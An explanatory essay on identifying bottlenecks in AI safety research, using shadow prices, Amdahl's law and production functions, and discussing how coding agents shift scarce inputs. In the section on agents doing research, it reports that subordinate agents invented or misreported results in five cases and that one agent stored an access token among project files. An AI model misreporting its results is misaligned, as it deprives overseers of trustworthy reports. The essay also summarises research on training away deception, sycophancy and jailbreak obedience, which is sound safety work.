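# Identifying scarce resources and bottlenecks in AI safety research

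## What a bottleneck in AI safety research is

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Much of it is experimental. For example, researchers train a model to conceal an objective and then check whether their detection methods can find it. Others examine the internal workings of trained models (interpretability) or build tests for dangerous abilities, and a smaller number work on mathematics and conceptual argument. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, university groups, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do this research.

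An *input* is anything that this work uses up or occupies. Engineer-weeks measure the time engineers spend writing code and running experiments. Supervisor-weeks measure the time senior researchers spend choosing the question, noticing when a result looks wrong and reading drafts. A GPU-hour is one hour on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs models. Many projects also need access to a company's model, from a rate-limited interface to the weights (the numbers set during training). Money can buy most of these inputs, though often not at short notice, and deciding who gets the money also takes someone's time.

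The *bottleneck*, or binding constraint, is the input that would raise useful research output the most per unit of cost if increased while the others stayed fixed. In economics, an input's *marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of it when nothing else changes. Its *shadow price* is the extra output from one more unit after the group has adjusted its plans to make the best use of it. The two are equal for a group that does only one kind of project, and both are zero if the input is in surplus.

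### A group with three inputs

Suppose that a project takes 4 engineer-weeks, 1 supervisor-week and 2,000 GPU-hours, and that a group has 40 engineer-weeks, 6 supervisor-weeks and 30,000 GPU-hours for the quarter. That is enough engineering for 10 projects, enough supervision for 6 and enough compute for 15. Every project needs all three inputs, so the group completes the smallest of these numbers:

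projects = min(40/4, 6/1, 30,000/2,000) = min(10, 6, 15) = 6

Six projects use 24 engineer-weeks and 12,000 GPU-hours, leaving 16 engineer-weeks and 18,000 GPU-hours idle. One more supervisor-week would allow a seventh project that uses some of these idle resources, so supervision has a shadow price of one project per week. Engineering and compute have shadow prices of zero because adding more of either, even a hundred engineer-weeks, would not allow another project without more supervision.

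This lasts only until the idle engineer-weeks run out. Each added supervisor-week uses four of them, and at 10 supervisor-weeks none are left.

| Supervisor-weeks | Projects completed | Gain from 1 more supervisor-week | Gain from 4 more engineer-weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Once the group has 11 supervisor-weeks, engineering is the bottleneck. If the group keeps adding engineers and supervisors together, it reaches 15 projects and then runs out of GPU-hours.

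The table groups engineer-weeks in fours because it counts only whole projects. When engineering is the bottleneck, an extra engineer-week is worth a quarter of a project as a rate, but three extra weeks would not complete another project. In its manual, the optimisation software maker AIMMS defines the shadow price as a rate of change and considers such figures of very limited use for problems in whole numbers. A group that finishes three or four projects a year has this kind of problem, so it will learn more by asking what combination of inputs would complete the next project.

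Real groups also choose between kinds of project, and more than one input can then have a positive shadow price. Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) gives an abstract problem whose numbers can illustrate this. Suppose an interpretability study is worth 3 points and an evaluation is worth 5. The group has 4 slots for access to a model's weights, 12 tester-weeks and 18 units of compute. Each study uses 1 slot and 3 units of compute, and each evaluation uses 2 tester-weeks and 2 units of compute. The best plan is 2 studies and 6 evaluations, for 36 points. A fifth access slot changes nothing, since two of the four are already idle. A thirteenth tester-week changes the best plan to 1⅔ studies and 6½ evaluations, which loses 1 point from interpretability but gains 2.5 from evaluations, for a total of 37.5. A nineteenth unit of compute instead raises the total from 36 to 37. The shadow prices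 are therefore 0 for access, 1.5 for testers and 1 for compute.

Which of these is the bottleneck depends on what they cost. If a tester-week costs twice as much as a unit of compute, the price of one unit of compute buys 0.75 points when spent on testers and 1 point when spent on compute, so compute is the bottleneck despite its lower shadow price. Dividing by cost also keeps the choice of units from affecting the comparison. The lecture warns students not to rewrite "2x ≤ 12" as "x ≤ 6" before adding a unit, because that changes the answer (here it doubles, from 1.5 to 3). Counting testers in fortnights instead of weeks would also double their shadow price, even though the group itself would be the same.

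*The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* argues that a shadow price may already have running costs subtracted from it, in which case it is less than the most a group should pay for another unit. If a group values each project after subtracting the supervisor's salary, for example, the shadow price of a supervisor-week is the most it should pay on top of that salary, perhaps as a recruiter's fee.

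### What people mistake for a bottleneck

It is easy to mistake an expensive input for a bottleneck. Compute may well be the three-input group's largest expense, but it is also the input the group has most to spare. A high market price reflects what the chips are worth to other buyers. If anything, a high price counts against buying more, since the definition divides by cost.

An input can also be in small supply without being a bottleneck, because that depends on how much is available relative to how much each project needs. The group has 12 supervisor-weeks compared with 40 engineer-weeks, but engineering is still the bottleneck. A nonprofit with one lawyer has enough legal help if a project needs only half a day of legal advice.

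Complaints about a shortage are harder to dismiss, because the people making them often know their own work well. But employers can struggle to hire for reasons other than a lack of capable people. MIT Technology Review's *The myth of the skills gap* compared claims of a shortage of American technicians with survey data on vacancies. Only 15 percent of IT help desks reported extended vacancies for technicians. A little over a quarter of clinical laboratories had at least one long-term opening, and many of these openings were on the overnight shift, which suggests that pay was too low for the hard conditions. Jobs in AI safety are very different, so these figures aren't evidence about that field, but they are a reason to ask what an employer has offered before accepting that nobody can do the job.

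Raising pay to attract staff can be expensive, though. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises all salaries by 10 percent to attract one more person. The newcomer effectively costs about double the old salary, and that is the figure to use when calculating output per unit of cost.

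The same piece discusses a 2018 survey in which organisations told 80,000 Hours they would pay a great deal to keep their recent hires. Their answers do not show that hiring more such people was their greatest need, because a hiring round brings costs, delays and the risk of a bad choice, none of which arise when a good employee stays.

### One group, one moment

Everything so far has been about a particular group with a particular stock of inputs. People more often make claims about the whole field, and "the field is talent-constrained" is the most familiar of them. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) gave the phrase a workable meaning: a kind of talent constrains a cause if adding a paid worker who has it would create much more progress than adding funding equal to that person's salary. Like the definition of a bottleneck above, this compares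 gains at the margin for equal cost. (Whether talent or money is the scarcer of the two is an old dispute, and a matter for the discussion of money.)

Even when it is clearly defined, the claim that the field is talent-constrained can be true on average and false for most groups. Suppose that at three of ten groups, one more researcher would add 10 units of useful output a year, and the same money spent on compute would add nothing. At the other seven, the researcher would add nothing and the compute would add 2 units. On average, the researcher adds 3 units and the compute 1.4, so the field as a whole is talent-constrained. Yet seven of the ten groups should buy compute, and a funder who paid for a researcher at every group would waste most of the money.

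Adding up the field's inputs can also misidentify the bottleneck. At 4 engineer-weeks and 1 supervisor-week per project, the group with 40 engineer-weeks and 6 supervisor-weeks completes 6 projects. Another group with 12 engineer-weeks, 9 supervisor-weeks and enough compute completes 3. Their combined 52 engineer-weeks and 15 supervisor-weeks would be enough for 13 projects, and those totals make engineering look like the shortage, even though the first group leaves 16 engineer-weeks unused. The groups complete 9 projects instead of 13 because they do not share staff. 80,000 Hours lists coordination, the extent to which existing resources work together, as a separate bottleneck.

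"Talent" is also too broad a term. 80,000 Hours came to think that problem areas are rarely short of talent in general. It named four kinds of people that AI work then lacked, from machine-learning researchers able to do field-defining work to operations staff who could run a nonprofit of fewer than 50 people. An organisation can be short of a skill, money, both or neither. Several organisations in the 2018 survey said they were short of neither, which is possible if they were limited by management capacity or uncertainty about the plan.

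The bottleneck also changes over time and depends on how far ahead one looks. By the time of that survey, some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier were drawing so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. Employers who describe their constraints usually have the next year or so in mind, while a person deciding what to train for needs to know what will be scarce over the next 5 to 20 years.

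Relieving a bottleneck can move it to another stage. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an essay written when GPT-3 was still a natural subject for experiments, describes a series of bottlenecks that a newcomer meets. Spending money only on training programmes would leave more graduates waiting for jobs at the few organisations that could employ them. New organisations would help, but founders without a reputation cannot get grants because grantmakers lack the time to examine unknown applicants closely. Existing organisations could grow instead, but each new employee needs supervision from someone the organisation already trusts.

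### Two inputs that bind together

In the row of the table above with 10 supervisor-weeks and 40 engineer-weeks, adding either one supervisor-week or four engineer-weeks alone would not let the group complete another project. Taken literally, the definition implies that the group has no bottleneck. That cannot be right, because the group would complete an eleventh project if it had more of both.

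This problem also arises in linear programming, and *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) sets out the remedy, which is to give each input two shadow prices. The buying price is the output one more unit would add, and the selling price is the output lost with one unit fewer. In the awkward row, both inputs have a buying price of zero, but their selling prices are one project per supervisor-week and a quarter of a project per engineer-week. The group would therefore gain nothing from more of either input alone, but would complete fewer projects if it had less of either.

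Standard software can hide the difference between the effect of an increase and the effect of a decrease. In Ho's numerical example, which minimises a cost subject to three requirements, raising one requirement by 0.1 added 1.8 to the cost, but lowering it by 0.1 saved nothing. Commercial programs reported a single value for that requirement, either 18 per unit or zero, depending on which of two equally good solutions they found. People can also mistake one of these values for the only one. A director who thinks about losing a supervisor will call supervision priceless, even if gaining another supervisor would add nothing. This is another reason to be careful with what organisations say they would pay to keep their staff, since those figures reflect the loss from having fewer staff and not the gain from having more.

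It makes sense to treat the pair as one input. A bundle of 1 supervisor-week and 4 engineer-weeks yields one project, and the group can compare the bundle's cost with that of other possible purchases. Exact ties like this one will be rare, but near-ties are probably common because a well-run group does not keep large surpluses for long. In a near-tie, buying a little of the scarcer input helps, but buying more of it alone does nothing.

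### A missing idea

Sometimes a group has staff, chips and money and still no experiment worth running. 80,000 Hours lists "insights", new ideas about how to solve the problem, as a bottleneck. That seems right in ordinary speech, but insights fit the definition badly because nobody can order one more unit of insight, and an idea is not used up when somebody uses it.

An idea changes the recipe for turning inputs into research. Suppose someone in the three-input group finds a way to run projects with half the supervision. Six supervisor-weeks are now enough for 12 projects, but engineering limits output to 10, up from 6. Four extra supervisor-weeks would have raised output by the same amount, but every other group can copy the new method using almost no resources. An idea can also raise the value of each project while the number stays the same. In both cases, the idea has no shadow price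 because there is no stock of ideas to which one could add a unit.

A missing idea can be distinguished from two inputs that bind together, because buying more of both inputs helps in the second case, while buying more of everything doesn't make up for a missing idea. It only produces more projects of a kind that wasn't useful to begin with. The definition has to include the word "useful" because a group that counted only finished papers would not notice the problem.

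Commenters on *How to turn money into AI safety?* disagreed about whether money can help when nobody yet understands a field's problem. One argued that the usual ways of expanding a field fail in that case. Nobody can write the textbook because nobody knows what belongs in it, and organisations cannot take on many more people because they do not know how to split the problem into parts that people could work on in parallel. Another replied that this ignorance is a reason to send many people in different directions, which requires neither a textbook nor scarce supervisors. The first commenter accepted this at small scale, but expected that with a great deal of money, people would start working on whatever looked good to the funders.

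The two positions differ less than they seem to. Funders can pay for attempts at an idea, even though they cannot buy the idea itself, and they can count those attempts in months of an able person's time with freedom to explore. The definition can then apply to whatever limits the number of serious attempts. Estimates of what each attempt is worth will be very rough, so the field should trust them less than its figures for GPU-hours.

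### Goldratt's rule and its limits

People draw a practical rule from this: relieving anything but the bottleneck adds nothing. The rule comes from the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt, who presented it in his 1984 novel *The Goal* as part of his theory of constraints. In his procedure, a manager finds the constraint, gets as much as possible out of it as it stands, makes the rest of the organisation keep to its pace, and only then pays to enlarge it. The manager then looks for the next constraint, because something else will have become the bottleneck.

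This is good advice for the group with six supervisor-weeks. Before recruiting anybody, it should relieve its supervisors of expense claims and routine reports. It should also start no more than six projects, since a seventh would sit half-finished until someone could review it.

The rule holds exactly only when the recipe is fixed and a single input limits output. When two inputs limit output, adding more of just one can raise output, as in the Brown University problem, or have no effect, as in the tied row of the table. And if engineers or AI systems can do part of the supervisors' work, adding more of them eases a shortage of supervisors, even if they are already plentiful.

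The case for spending only on the current bottleneck is also weaker when an input is slow to produce. Goldratt wrote about factories, where a manager can see parts piling up in front of the slow machine and can often act within weeks. A senior researcher, by contrast, takes years to train. A funder who waits until supervision is the bottleneck before paying to train supervisors will be late, so it can make sense to spend on an input that is in surplus today.

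A shadow price of zero also doesn't mean that the surplus is waste. The three-input group uses 24 of its 40 engineer-weeks. If it cut the other 16, one engineer's illness would be enough to stop a project and leave the supervisors without work. Goldratt's method keeps spare capacity around the constraint so that the scarcest input never has to wait for a more plentiful one.

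## Why the scarce resource changes as AI systems improve

A research group's bottleneck can change even when its staff and equipment stay the same. Safety researchers study AI systems and also use them as tools, so a better system changes how much of each input a project needs. The bottleneck can change in four ways: automation makes an input easier to obtain, experiments come to need larger or newer models, new behaviour in models raises new questions, and companies restrict access to their newest models.

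The group with 40 engineer-weeks, 6 supervisor-weeks and 30,000 GPU-hours completed six projects a quarter, with supervision as its bottleneck. Suppose it adopts coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little help. Each project now takes 1 engineer-week instead of 4. But variations of an experiment now take almost no effort to try, so researchers try many more, and each project uses 6,000 GPU-hours instead of 2,000.

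projects = min(40/1, 6/1, 30,000/6,000) = min(40, 6, 5) = 5

Compute is now the bottleneck, and the group completes one project fewer than before. Saving engineering time didn't help, because 16 engineer-weeks were already idle. The new style makes sense only if the extra experiments make each project more useful. If a new-style project is worth 1.5 old-style ones, five of them are worth 7.5, more than the old total of 6. A mixture of four new-style projects and two old-style ones is worth even more, at 8, and uses 28,000 GPU-hours and all six supervisor-weeks.

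The same agents help a group far more when it is short of engineers. The group with 12 engineer-weeks and 9 supervisor-weeks used to complete 3 projects. If it has 54,000 GPU-hours, it can now use agents to complete 9 before it runs out of supervisor-weeks.

### When automation makes an input cheap

Amdahl's law gives the effect of automation on how long a project takes. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, but it applies to any job with several parts. If a share *p* of the time goes on one part, and that part becomes *s* times faster, then

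speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a ten-week project consists of six weeks of engineering and four weeks of choosing the question, waiting for runs and checking results. If engineering becomes 10 times faster, it takes 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 4.6, so the project is about 2.2 times faster. Making engineering 20 times faster instead of 10 would save only another 0.3 weeks, and even instant engineering would make the project only 2.5 times faster. Halving the other four weeks would save two weeks.

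Research doesn't quite fit the law's assumptions that the parts follow one another and that the slow parts stay the same size. Engineers often write code while earlier experiments are running, in which case faster coding saves less time than the formula suggests. And if faster coding leads to more experiments, there are more results to check.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a more general limit for research at AI companies. It divides the research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, output cannot exceed (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what the people could produce alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how far extra output on one task can make up for a lack of output on another. With 60 percent of tasks automated, the limit is 2.5 times if extra output cannot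 compensate at all (σ = 0), the same as Amdahl's. It is about 10 times at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and over 200 times at the top of his range, 0.83. He took the central value from an existing economic model and did not measure it, so no single one of these limits should be relied on. But in every case, the tasks left to people eventually limit total output, which economists call a Baumol effect.

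Automation probably won't reach all tasks at the same pace. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with designing new model architectures. A safety group can check fairly easily whether a program runs, but it is very hard to check whether a model has a hidden objective. That suggests engineering will become plentiful well before supervision does.

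AI labour also runs on chips, so automating engineering turns some of the demand for engineers into demand for compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models to write the company's own code) had grown 100-fold in six months, though they think it was still a small part of research spending because it started from very little. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems that can do more kinds of task but need just as much compute for each one only spread the same chips over more work. In 80 percent of his simulations, the compute efficiency of AI systems limited the acceleration of AI progress more than the range of tasks they could do.

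### When experiments need larger or newer models

Compute can become scarce even if a group has more of it every year. As companies train larger models, researchers who want results that hold for those models need more compute for each experiment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures this by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training. If research compute doubles while training compute quadruples, the company can run half as many experiments near the size of its largest models.

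This matters less if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Whitfill and Wu allow for that with a multiplier, so that if an experiment at a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate about how fast AI could improve itself. There is some evidence that they do. The research organisation Forethought points out, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so far fewer near-frontier experiments are possible. If such experiments had been essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did.

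Safety researchers can use small models for some purposes, such as debugging an interpretability method. But a small model's failure to plan a cyberattack is almost no evidence that the newest model would fail too. Applying a method to a full-size model can also be very expensive. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers searched one of the company's models for features, the internal patterns that correspond to concepts. They thought that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model had.

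### New behaviour and restricted access

When a model does something that earlier models could not do, the old tests no longer cover what matters. Senior people do most of the work of deciding what to measure instead, designing a test and working out whether it measures the right thing. Suppose the group with coding agents takes on such questions, and each project now needs 1.5 supervisor-weeks instead of 1. The group then has enough supervision for 4 projects and enough of its other two inputs for 40 and 5, so supervision is the bottleneck again.

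Tests can also take more of other people's time as models improve. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To find out how long tasks take, METR times skilled professionals attempting them. Tadepalli uses METR's estimate that the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If an evaluation team wants three timed attempts at each of 20 tasks, it needs 60 hours of work when the tasks are an hour long and 960 hours when they are 16 hours long. At METR's rate, a model's horizon would grow from one hour to 16 hours in about 17 months. Coding agents cannot take over these attempts, because the attempts measure how long people take.

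Answering some new questions requires an input that a research group has never used before. For example, models that hold long, friendly conversations have led researchers to ask whether users come to depend on them emotionally, and researchers need to study users to find out.

Restricted access can stop a project that has every other input. If a company lets the group use its newest model for only two projects this quarter, the group can do two projects on that model, and whatever else it has must go to work on older ones. The kind of access matters as well. A team that tests a model by sending it questions can work through an interface, whereas most interpretability research needs the weights. The same restriction can therefore leave one team almost untouched and stop another completely. (The terms that companies offer, and the price of compute, belong with the discussion of those two inputs.)

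Access also fits awkwardly with the definition of a bottleneck, because it may not be for sale at any price. If it isn't, it cannot be the group's best purchase, however much another slot would add to the group's output. For a company that could grant the slot with a few hours of staff time, giving access may be the cheapest way anywhere to increase safety research.

### How well labour can replace compute

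So far, each project has used inputs in fixed amounts, but real researchers have some choice. They can think harder about which experiment to run, stop unpromising runs early or make their code more efficient. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is compute, L is labour and α is the weight on compute. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, they replace each other at a constant rate. At ρ = 0, one percent more labour always raises output by the same percentage (the Cobb–Douglas case). Below zero, the inputs are complements, and for a given amount of compute, output has a limit that it can't exceed however much labour is added. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the fixed recipe of the three-input group, where the scarcer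 input alone determines output.

Many authors use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. It is the percentage by which an organisation raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how output changes from a starting value of 1 if compute stays fixed and has a weight of one half.

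| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | no ceiling |

The last column varies far more than the third. On most of these assumptions, a group with ten times as much labour would get between two and four times the output, so the exact value of ρ matters much less to that group than to people asking what millions of automated researchers could do.

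### What the estimates say

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and labor are substitutes.

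This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Although GPU-hours became cheaper, the price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

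Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of possible near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. It also means that once they control for training compute, only headcount varies in the ratio they are trying to explain, and the headcounts include product and operations staff. The first estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

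Later work has not settled the matter. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, took the Cobb–Douglas case as a baseline and set the weights by spending, with compute making up about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. On these assumptions, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises research effort by only 26 percent. Forethought, in what it describes as a rough research note, guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, because researchers can save compute in many ways that have no equivalent in a factory. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,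 twice the compute, or both.

None of these estimates applies to safety research as a whole. They concern companies whose research makes AI systems more capable, and they assume that a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs. A nonprofit with a grant for salaries and a donated allocation of chips can't exchange one for the other. Much safety research also uses little compute, and some uses none, so extra labour may help more there than in the companies' main research. It could help less in work that has to use the newest models, because researchers can't learn what a new model will do by thinking harder about an old one.

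The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions does apply to safety research, though. A safety group may have more GPU-hours than ever but be able to run fewer experiments on current models. It should decide which of the two its research needs before asking whether more staff could make up for a shortage.

### Different approaches need different inputs

Claims about the whole field's bottleneck are also risky because research approaches use such different inputs. Alignment theory is the field's mathematical and conceptual work. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, for example by having another AI system point out errors. The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on what each kind of work involves.

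| Approach | Engineering | Senior judgement | Compute | Access to newest models | Other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment theory | Low | Very high | Very low | Low | None |
| Interpretability | High | High | High at full size | High, including weights | Few |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | Medium to high | Medium | Often human judges |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | High | Medium to high | Medium | Very high | Skilled testers |
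| Studies with human participants | Low to medium | High | Low | Medium | Very high |

Survey evidence supports the last row. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. Respondents rated how much different barriers had affected them, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Uncertainty about methods averaged 1.6 overall, but 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among those who study AI's effects in society.

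In interviews, researchers described what takes time and money. One had a complete proposal for a study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and couldn't pay the estimated $300,000. Another said computational work cost less than $1,000 per paper. The ratio of 300 to 1 is only an illustration, because it compares two people's figures for very different kinds of project. Other interviewees described waiting for ethics approval, struggling to reach doctors and patients, and recruiting repeatedly because scammers had posed as participants.

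Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of one conference. About 70 percent of their respondents worked in universities, and company researchers were underrepresented. The ratings also measure how strongly researchers felt each barrier, not how much more they would achieve if it were eased. Lack of time could mean many things, including too few staff. Still, better coding agents seem unlikely to help much with recruitment or ethics approval.

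Suppose that programming and data analysis take up 20 percent of a year-long study with human participants. By Amdahl's law, making them ten times faster speeds up the study by a factor of 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.2, compared with 2.2 for the project that was 60 percent engineering. By the time the study is finished, companies may have replaced the model it was about. One interviewee said that companies update some models too often for researchers to evaluate each version with people.

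Many researchers already use AI systems in place of participants to simulate human reactions. Whether this works depends on the research question. One interviewee thought simulation might be the more practical way to study effects on large populations. But a simulated user's report of feeling dependent on a chatbot is poor evidence that real users feel that way. Bo and colleagues think the field already relies too heavily on such substitutes.

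Suppose a company releases a model that is much better at programming and more capable in general. An evaluation team can build its tests in days instead of weeks, but the model passes the old tests, so the team needs harder tasks and skilled people to attempt them. An interpretability team also saves engineering time, but it needs more chips to study a larger model, and the company may not share the weights. Scalable oversight researchers get a stronger AI critic, but they have to find questions that are too hard for their human judges and still have answers somebody can verify. Alignment theorists do little programming, so they save little time on it. They may produce more proofs if the model can draft them, but a senior theorist still has to read the drafts.

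The new model may even make things worse for studies with human participants. One interviewee in Bo et al. described a colleague who ran large human studies but wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a few months' work on one gives a good result. Coding agents could shorten those months to weeks, while recruiting a few hundred participants would take as long as before.

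## Engineering time and its automation

Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that a shortage of engineers limited the company's safety work, and that other organisations he had spoken to felt the same. He said that anyone who could write a substantial pull request for a major machine-learning library should expect an interview. A *pull request* is a set of proposed changes to a shared program, which other developers can review before merging it. In a job notice a few days later, Jones said that all of Anthropic's research came down to pull requests. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the argument to designers, product managers and founders.

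Jones was recruiting for his employer, so his post is better evidence of Anthropic's hiring needs than of what the whole field lacked. He may well have been right at the time, but his claim is now out of date. By April 2026, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests at a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

### What research engineers do

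Research engineers turn questions into working experiments. They get models running on rented GPUs, write the code that trains or tests them, and build any environment the experiment needs, such as a simulated office in which a model could leak a secret. They find out why runs crash, and they compute statistics and draw charts from the results. They also maintain their team's shared code, review one another's changes, and work out whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug.

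Agents can now do most of this when a project is new and self-contained. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt, which is close to safety research. The other, from the University of Toronto, was the general machine-learning problem of detecting when a model's input data has shifted from what was expected. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPUs and the open web. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

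The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset finished papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, supplied credentials, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

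The work was a bit messy. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files. The code sprawled across many folders, although Kirgis and colleagues note that academic code often does too. In five cases, subordinate agents invented or misreported results. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents lacked research taste more than engineering skill. They began with hypotheses much like the authors', but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration, but settled on a method after five. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, even though both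 finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. In a rerun of the Toronto question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the entire budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and some of the core team had already taken the position that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. More capable models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The finding about engineering will almost certainly hold for those models, but their papers might not be rejected.

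### When a program can keep score

Opus 4.8 did much better at a scored safety task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked it to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). Unlike most of the evidence on coding agents, this experiment, which came partly from Anthropic, involved actual safety research.

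For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once another copy of Opus 4.8 approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then looked at the other agents' findings and tried again.

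The score on each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 64 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 4 percent on another, the ordinary average is 34 percent but the geometric mean is 16 percent. The geometric mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not do well by improving just one. The program also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

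On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had already written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

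Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The human researchers never saw how their ideas performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal distribution, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations too high by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Researchers who had been able to run their ideas even once would probably have noticed and changed something. A fairer test would give people the same GPU and feedback for the same 48 hours.

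In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. All the agents first read the same published research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were versions of one approach that built on earlier published work.

Chen and colleagues used the same model as Kirgis and colleagues, and it was able to do the engineering in both experiments. The results probably differ mainly because Chen and colleagues had already picked the failures, validated the benchmarks and decided what counted as success. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they did that badly.

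### What happens in ordinary software

The largest studies of coding agents cover ordinary software, not safety research. They are still useful because they follow the work after the code is written.

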